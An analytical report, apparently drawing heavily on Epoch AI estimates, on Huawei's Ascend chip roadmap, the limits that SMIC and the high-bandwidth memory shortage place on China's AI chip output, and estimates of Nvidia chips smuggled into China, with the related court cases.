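| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit PFLOPS | 4-bit PFLOPS | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
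| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 |

Before this update, Epoch AI judged that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It also expected Nvidia's lead in 4-bit arithmetic to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin would compete with Huawei's 950. If Huawei's 960DT arrives on time, the gap will fall to about ninefold early that year.

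Epoch's broader judgement still holds under the new dates, though the lag now depends more on the measure. In 8-bit arithmetic, the first Ascend on the roadmap to pass Nvidia's B200 is the 980, due in 2029, about five years after the B200 came out in late 2024. In 4-bit arithmetic, the 970 would match the B300 about three years after the B300's release. Huawei is closest in memory bandwidth, where the 960DT would pass the B200 a little over two years after the B200's release, if Huawei can get enough fast memory.

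Huawei will have to achieve most of these gains without much denser transistors. Epoch AI expects the 970 to use SMIC's next process, which should raise density by only about 20%. To reach 3.6 times the 950's 8-bit speed with no other improvement, the 970 would need about three times as much silicon, or some 2,400 square millimetres. Huawei would have to fit several large dies into each package, and a single failure during assembly can waste all of them.

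Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, stacking logic dies and connecting them with very dense copper contacts. Huawei is trying it first on phone chips, which are small and run cool, and reports that partial stacking raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%. Large AI chips are much harder to stack, partly because both dies have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone chips would work, compared with about 1% of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies.

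Huawei's Xu said that mainland China would lag in chipmaking processes "for a relatively long time", and that Huawei's strategy was to build better systems from the chips it could make. The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship its Feynman generation, reportedly also with stacked logic, in 2028. Epoch estimates that Feynman will fit nearly four times as many transistors into a given area as Huawei's 2028 Ascends.

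## Why can China not make more AI chips?

China's chip industry is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies have barely begun to make it, and the United States stops foreign companies from selling it there. China also lacks the machines for printing the most advanced logic dies, so the chips it makes are much slower than Nvidia's.

Huawei accounts for about four-fifths of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The total computing power of each year's chips grows more slowly, from about 530,000 to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), because the new Ascend 950 performs fewer calculations per second than the 910C.

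Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Its average chip is also six to seven times as fast, so its total output of computing power, 23 million H100e, is about 26 times Huawei's. Even at the favourable end of Epoch's range, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's output is also too small to stop China's share of the world's compute from falling. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 52 million H100e during 2026, Chinese companies will need to add about 1.7 million to keep the share they had at the end of 2025. Huawei will supply about half of that.

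### Printing logic dies without EUV

A chip factory prints circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies. Its lithography machines print the circuits using light, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer details. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and export controls have kept them out of China. SMIC therefore has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

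SMIC can still print fine details by multipatterning. For example, if a circuit needs lines 40 nanometres apart but the machine can only print them 80 nanometres apart, SMIC can print every second line, then shift the pattern by 40 nanometres and print the rest. Each extra exposure takes up machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers, and a small alignment error can ruin the layer.

This method has brought SMIC to the 7-nanometre class, a generation that TSMC's customers used around 2020. Nvidia's last AI chip of that class was the A100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

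SMIC also has to throw away many of the large dies it prints. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies that work is:

share of working dies = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch's example, in which 70% of phone chips work, implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, a wafer would produce roughly the following:

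| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies | 14 | 50 |
| Complete chips, with two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| Computing power per wafer | 5 H100e | 13 H100e |

The 950 is slower than the 910C, but Huawei gets more than twice as much computing power from each wafer by making 950s instead. Halving the defect rate would also raise the number of working dies for the 950 from 50 to about 85 per wafer.

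### Is SMIC the bottleneck?

On these numbers, SMIC should be able to make enough dies for Huawei in 2026. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends includes about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs. If SMIC made every die and a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei would need about 11,000 wafers a month to make them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

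This calculation may overestimate SMIC's output. The 950 uses SMIC's newest process, N+3, which may have more defects than in Epoch's example and may account for only part of SMIC's advanced capacity.

SMIC also has many customers besides Huawei. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. Makers of phone chips also compete for it, and their small dies are better business for SMIC because a larger share of them work. A smaller designer such as Cambricon may therefore run short of logic dies even if Huawei doesn't.

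SMIC's factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. That was up from 93.7% in the previous quarter, when James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that SMIC had told customers to expect "fairer pricing". SMIC therefore has little idle capacity overall, but these figures include simple chips for cars and household electronics, so they don't show how full its advanced lines are.

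Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until at least mid-2028 (Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC can't expand quickly because some of the equipment it orders takes more than 24 months to arrive (24-ore's *SMIC*, citing Reuters).

### The dies that TSMC made

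Huawei hardly needed SMIC for the Ascends it sold in 2024 and 2025, because it had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. It placed the orders through intermediaries, and one of them, Sophgo, bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers for it in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Those 2.9 million dies could have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei made in the two years. Huawei made about 600,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two. Those chips contain 1.9 million dies in total. If a fifth of all chips failed in packaging, Huawei would have needed 2.4 million dies.

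It is unclear how many dies SMIC made in that time. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was producing large numbers by 2025, and that many were waiting for memory. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C, partly because Huawei's next chip was going to be slower. The 950's smaller dies are consistent with either account, since Huawei would want smaller dies whenever it moved most of its production to SMIC.

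Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026. They also believed that TSMC was still making Huawei's network switches and server processors, ordered through shell companies. If so, this indirectly helped Huawei make Ascends, because SMIC would otherwise have had to use some of its advanced capacity for those parts.

### The tools SMIC can still get

US controls on chipmaking tools started during the first Trump administration and have since become much stricter, but they have large gaps. ASML's NXT:1980, a deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine, can make 7-nanometre chips, and in 2025 ASML could still sell it to some SMIC factories. The US restricts many tools only if the buyer makes advanced chips, so a factory that says it makes older types can buy the same equipment.

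Japan and the Netherlands also take months to copy new American controls, and sometimes never do. Patel and colleagues found that Chinese companies use the delay to buy years' worth of equipment. Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. It was building its own network of factories, and some reports suggested that their combined production could exceed SMIC's by 2026. That apparently hasn't happened for advanced chips, since Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry in August 2026. But a foundry makes chips for other companies, so the description may leave out factories that Huawei runs for itself.

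China is also learning to make lithography machines. In July 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer details, and SMIC needs them for multipatterning. A reliable Chinese version would protect SMIC against tighter controls on ASML's DUV machines, but it would not let SMIC print finer circuits than it does now.

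The machines China already makes in quantity are less advanced. Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reported in November that machines from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment had processed more than 10 million wafers for Chinese chipmakers. These "dry" machines use light with a longer wavelength, so they are suitable only for the coarser layers of an advanced chip.

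A Chinese EUV machine is much further away. One startup has shown a 15-watt light source, which is years from viability according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts. A weaker source requires longer exposures, so the machine processes fewer wafers. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a way to position the wafer to within about a nanometre. Jo (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to end SMIC's dependence on DUV until after 2030.

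### The stockpile of foreign memory

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer thins the DRAM dies, etches holes through them, fills the holes with copper and stacks eight or twelve dies. The copper lets signals travel straight up and down through the stack. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 90% chance of being good, 43% of eight-layer stacks and 28% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

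SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China and gave exporters until 31 December to comply fully. News of the controls had been circulating for months, so Chinese buyers were ready, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone. Patel and colleagues put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, of which 11.4 million came directly from Samsung.

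A 910C needs eight of these stacks, which hold 16 gigabytes each. By Epoch AI's assumptions, the stockpile was used up as follows:

- Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It used 7.6 million of them by the end of 2025, for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. About 1.5 million of these were in chips that failed in packaging.
- The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after packaging failures.

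Epoch adds another 150,000 910Cs for 2026 because the use of smuggled HBM in 2025 left part of the stockpile unused. This brings the total to 430,000 chips and uses up the stockpile.

Smuggled HBM is the least certain part of the estimate, and Epoch calls its own figure for it highly speculative. Some of it entered China attached to chips that didn't work, which buyers presumably wanted only for their memory. Epoch estimated the quantity from the financial accounts of two Samsung distributors. It counted any revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled HBM and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte.

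The controls apply to HBM sold separately, but an H200 comes with 141 gigabytes of it attached, so a licence to export the chip also covers its memory. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong hold about 85 million gigabytes of HBM, nearly four times as much as Epoch expects Huawei to get from Chinese manufacturers in 2026.

### Memory for 1.5 million chips

Huawei's production in 2026 depends on several kinds of memory, most of which can't go into its best chip:

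| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 |

The last column is Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip. Chips with Chinese HBM make up only about 14% of the computing power. Chips with foreign HBM make up more than 40%, and most of that will disappear when the stockpile runs out. To replace the 910Cs in 2027, Huawei would need to make about 650,000 additional 950DTs, which need 2.6 million stacks of HBM.

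The estimate for Chinese HBM looks too high for 2026. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, did not plan to begin even limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation, until the last two months of the year. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October, put the share of usable chips at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

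CXMT has also sent Huawei samples of the older HBM3, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concluded in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that it had produced any. Epoch assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, which would be enough for about 28,000 of the 950DTs.

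Huawei's 2026 output may also be lower because it plans to start large-scale supply of 950DT systems only around the end of the year. If all 320,000 of the 950DTs slipped into 2027, its 2026 output would fall to about 1.2 million chips, equivalent to 720,000 H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's.

There is also some doubt about the 950PR, because Huawei won't say who makes the chip's memory. If Huawei is using real HBM for 750,000 chips, it must have a large supplier that Epoch's model leaves out.

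The HBM shortage has pushed up prices. Chinese chipmakers have been buying HBM on the grey market for several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. By September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. That is far above the $20,000 that Epoch assumed for the chip, although Huawei's price is for a whole card. The 910C's price had also risen by about a fifth since January, to more than 110,000 yuan.

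### Why CXMT can't simply switch to HBM

CXMT has three DRAM factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, but it allocated only about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects this allocation to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Output of finished Ascend chips will lag well behind these figures. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip, so chips completed in 2026 contain memory that CXMT began making between about August 2025 and July 2026, before most of the increase. Because of this delay and the gradual growth during the year, Epoch's 2026 estimate is a quarter of what it would be at CXMT's year-end rate.

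To convert a DRAM line to HBM, CXMT needs tools to make the vertical connections and to stack and bond the dies. The US restricts some of these tools, but Patel and colleagues found that CXMT had stockpiled equipment in 2024 and could still buy important machines from Japan. It could also use older, slower bonding machines. As of September 2025, the US had not put CXMT on its Entity List. Listing would have required suppliers to get a licence to sell CXMT most American technology. CXMT's Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM is due by the end of 2026.

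CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM. Because of the worldwide memory shortage, it made a gross margin of almost 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026. If it moves wafers to HBM, it can't sell them as ordinary DRAM at these prices, and most of the HBM it makes at first will be unusable. Chinese officials may want CXMT to make the switch anyway, because HBM matters so much to the country's AI companies. In trade talks in 2025, China asked the US to relax its HBM controls but, according to Patel and colleagues, didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

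### How Epoch gets a gap of nearly 200 times

Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone, without the stockpile, smuggling or slower memory. For 2026 the answer is about 120,000 H100e, which is nearly 200 times less than Nvidia. The gap is the product of two ratios:

gap in computing power = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

Multiplying the number of chips by the memory in each confirms the first ratio. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are mostly B300s and Rubins, with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, so they contain about 1.7 billion gigabytes. Epoch assumes that the first 950DTs have 96 gigabytes each, so 240,000 of them contain about 23 million. Nvidia's chips therefore have roughly 73 times as much usable HBM as the 950DTs.

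Nvidia also gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory, because its logic dies are faster. Combined with the 73-fold gap in memory, this would give Nvidia 197 times as much computing power as Huawei. The memory shortage is the larger problem in 2026, though Huawei's other sources of memory reduce the actual gap in computing power to about 26 times.

By 2028 the two problems are about equally large:

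| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. These figures are medians with wide ranges, but even at the extremes Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei. Epoch assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% by then, as other Chinese designers buy more.

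Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory is growing because its chips' computing power is increasing faster than their memory. Epoch expects the Rubin Ultra to have about 256 gigabytes, slightly less than Rubin, because Nvidia is short of HBM too. Huawei could also use less memory per unit of computing power, but it would then need more logic dies for the same amount of HBM, and SMIC's output could become the limit again.

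Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese manufacturers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its 2028 output would rise to only about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch considers that much smuggling implausible.

Huawei does much better in Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, in which it could make 12 to 18 million H100e in a year, about as much as the whole world added in 2025. Nvidia would still make roughly seven times as much, even if its output stopped growing in 2028. The case assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, compared with an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. Their HBM capacity would then be 18 times its level at the end of 2026. Epoch calls the calculation rough, and it depends on a guess about the memory capacity of one chip, the Ascend 980.

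### What divides the forecasts

Forecasts of Huawei's output for 2026 differ by a factor of almost 20:

| Forecast for 2026 | Ascend chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 | about 200,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, middle case | 1 million | 630,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2 million | 1.3 million |
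| Patel and colleagues, no shortage of HBM | more than 5 million | more than 3.8 million |

Patel and colleagues produced both the lowest and the highest figure, which differ only because of memory. They thought SMIC could print the dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks of HBM. The high figure also requires good yields at SMIC. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, the dies for 5 million 910Cs would take up nearly all of SMIC's advanced capacity, while the smaller dies for 5 million 950s would take up less than a third.

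Epoch's forecast is far above the low one mainly because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues wrote before Huawei announced that chip, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale inference. Huawei has since found a use for such memory in reading prompts, where memory speed matters less. H100e measures only arithmetic, so a 950PR counts the same as a 950DT, which has faster memory. If slow memory makes the 950PR a poor substitute, Huawei's useful output is closer to 500,000 H100e than to 880,000.

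The Council on Foreign Relations based its scenarios on public estimates of Huawei's production. In the high scenario, which the Council meant to be very generous, Huawei makes 4 million 950s in 2027. If all of them were 950DTs, they would need 16 million stacks of HBM in one year, more than China's entire stockpile of foreign HBM. Huawei could make that many chips only if most were 950PRs or if CXMT improved its yields much faster than it has so far.

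## How many banned chips have been smuggled into China?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of Nvidia chips into China, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median exceeds the 400,000 H100e that Nvidia officially sold to China from 2022 to 2025. Including the median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share of the world's AI compute from just over 5% to about 8.5%.

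Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch made two estimates. It used court cases and news reports to estimate how many chips smugglers diverted from legitimate supply chains outside China ("diversion"), and reports about Chinese dealers to estimate how many chips those dealers sold ("resale"). The two estimates should roughly agree because they cover mostly the same chips. Both are for 2024 and 2025 and include only chips that physically entered mainland China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

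### Chips that went missing abroad

To estimate diversion, Epoch listed the public allegations from indictments and news investigations, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves six A100s, while the two largest make up almost 90% of the computing power. One of these involves people linked to the server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100e), and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (111,000 H100e).

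This total could be too high, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It could also be too low, because much smuggling never comes to light. Epoch corrects for both:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each of Epoch's ranges. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, which gives about 106,000 H100e, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did, which gives about 55,000. The smaller cases add 28,000. Subtracting 20% for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000 H100e. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

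The detection rate matters more than anything else in this calculation:

| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled compute (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

There is little evidence for choosing between these rates. Epoch settled on a median of about 25% partly because researchers have estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because once they identify a smuggler they can trace that person's earlier sales. Epoch gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in its main text, but as 10% to 60% in a note.

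Using one detection rate for every case is also questionable. A scheme involving billions of dollars is probably harder to hide than one involving a few hundred chips, and large schemes account for most of the chips on the list. At a 25% detection rate, undetected smuggling would total about 455,000 H100e, more than three times the amount alleged in the Supermicro case. If most schemes of that size are detected, the true total is lower.

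But cases can take a long time to become public. US officials had blocked Supermicro's shipments to the company at the centre of that case long before prosecutors announced charges. More cases have emerged since Epoch published its estimate in April 2026. Police arrested a technology executive in California over $300 million of Nvidia servers, and Taiwan indicted nine people over smuggled B300s. Some of those chips may have moved in 2026, after the period covered by Epoch's estimate.

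### Chips on sale in China

Selling banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found almost 100 shops a month later. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

Epoch's resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by how much each one sells, a method it took from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The calculation is:

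smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips that dealers handle

For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Because these ranges are so skewed, their midpoints are best taken on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Some companies arrange their own imports. Epoch thinks dealers handle about 82% of all smuggled chips, which brings the total to about 145,000.

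Epoch's resale estimate allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US government was blocking H20 sales to China. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of banned chips in those months, and that one of them sold almost $400 million. For 2024 and 2025 together, the estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The number of chips per dealer is the weakest part of this estimate, since the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom. Dealers may also sell to each other, so the same chip could be counted twice. CNAS found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

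Epoch combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each and taking a weighted average. It gave the diversion estimate more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both estimates include a small chance of very high values, and one such value from either estimate is enough to make the average high.

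Averaging also narrows the range, because an extreme value in one estimate rarely coincides with an extreme value in the other. This makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is, since the two estimates share five cases and so aren't fully independent.

### How Epoch's estimate differs from earlier ones

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced the CNAS estimate for 2024. ChinaTalk then used it as the starting point for an estimate of 2025. Epoch's medians are higher than both:

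| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (CNAS and ChinaTalk) | 466,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Over the two years, Epoch counts about 23% more chips and assumes the average chip is about 19% faster, which makes its estimate of computing power 47% higher.

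The difference in speed comes from different assumptions about the mix of smuggled chips. For 2024, Epoch assumes that about 83% were H100s and H200s, while CNAS assumes 67%, with a larger share of old A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half were the much faster Blackwells, while ChinaTalk's numbers imply about 30%.

Epoch has good reasons for its higher figure. The Financial Times described the Blackwell B200 as the most sought-after and widely available chip on the Chinese black market, and the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of B200s from April 2025. If Epoch had used ChinaTalk's mix of chips, its 2025 estimate would be about 75,000 H100e lower.

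These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. CNAS's 90% range for 2024 was 17,000 to 772,000 chips. The three estimates roughly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers.

### What is proved about Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro (co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager and a contractor) with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but alleges that most of the rest went there too.

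The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many servers reached China. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start on 2 November. The sales manager is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Supermicro denied knowing about the operation and that Alibaba denied receiving the servers. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* still described the allegations as unproven in court.

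The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, at least 136,000 in total, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's figure of 50,000 missing chips is the difference between these two counts.

Some of the missing chips could have been waiting for installation. US officials who visited a data centre of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary in September 2024 found chips still in their boxes. They became suspicious but had no firm evidence of smuggling, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in the Taiwanese news report *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？* (UDN).

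On 17 November 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that it was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department had begun examining in 2024. The Justice Department announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed says it follows export rules. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether anyone re-exported the chips and has not cleared the company, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

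The most concrete new evidence is a server rack in Shanghai containing 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. On 30 November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that financing documents link the rack to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. But Gigabyte did not name the customer, and 72 chips are a tiny fraction of 50,000.

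With a 25% detection rate, the rough calculation gives a total of about 430,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's chips went to China and 780,000 if all of them did.

Courts have fully resolved only much smaller cases. A Houston-area businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over a scheme to export $160 million of H100s and H200s, which a prosecutor called the first conviction for diverting AI chips (KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025)). Epoch counts only 1,776 of those chips, worth about $50 million at the usual price, as having reached China. Prosecutors said they had stopped about $100 million of chips from leaving.

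| Case | H100e in Epoch's list | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea and one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Criminal investigation, no charges announced |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty pleas |

### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on smugglers being caught. Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments in 2024 and 2025.

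Smuggling would produce a gap like this. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, so smugglers have good reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs. They have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, since China doesn't enforce American export controls.

The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices implied by the Supermicro case, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. Megaspeed's missing chips cost about $1.7 billion, so they could account for only about half of the gap even if all of them went from Malaysia to China. If the rest is also smuggling, other large shipments through Malaysia went undetected, which would support Epoch's view that most smuggling does.

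The gap could also have causes other than smuggling. China may record a server as Malaysian because a factory there assembled it, while Malaysia records the export under Singapore or Hong Kong because the server went there first. Some of the servers may not contain AI chips.

Counts of individual shipments are far lower than these totals. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the prices in the Supermicro case, 660,000 H100e would cost almost $12 billion, nearly 900 times as much. C4ADS says its count is almost certainly too low because it included only chips explicitly mentioned in documents.

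Customs officers also stop relatively few smuggled chips. In October 2026, Malaysia seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) linked them to a syndicate suspected of five smuggling attempts.

### China's share with smuggled chips included

Chinese companies held about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025 without smuggled chips. Using 21 million H100e for the world, the middle of Epoch's 20 to 22 million, the share becomes:

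| Smuggled compute (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million | 5.2% |
| 290,000 | 1.4 million | 6.6% |
| 660,000 | 1.8 million | 8.4% |
| 1.6 million | 2.7 million | 12.9% |

This range covers only the uncertainty about smuggling. The estimates for Huawei and for the world total could also be wrong.

The world total stays the same because Epoch AI already counts the smuggled chips in it, under owners it doesn't list separately. It assumes that none of them came from the chips it assigns to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI.

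That assumption makes the top of the range hard to believe. After subtracting those companies and the official Chinese total, only about 3.3 million H100e remain for everyone else. Smugglers would have taken a fifth of this at the median estimate, and almost half at 1.6 million. That 3.3 million also has to cover dozens of smaller cloud companies, as well as government-backed projects, which provided 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

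Including smuggled chips also makes the recent fall in China's share smaller, at about one percentage point during 2025 instead of two. It raises the share at the end of 2024 from a little over 7% to about 9.5%. Smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100e in 2025, nearly as much as the 530,000 that Huawei supplied. With smuggled chips included, Nvidia and Huawei were roughly equal sources of China's AI compute that year, although Epoch AI described Huawei as having overtaken Nvidia as the leading source.

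The smuggled chips are also much more powerful than most other chips in China. By Epoch's median estimates, about 466,000 smuggled chips together provide three times as much computing power as the 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold there legally.

### Nvidia's position

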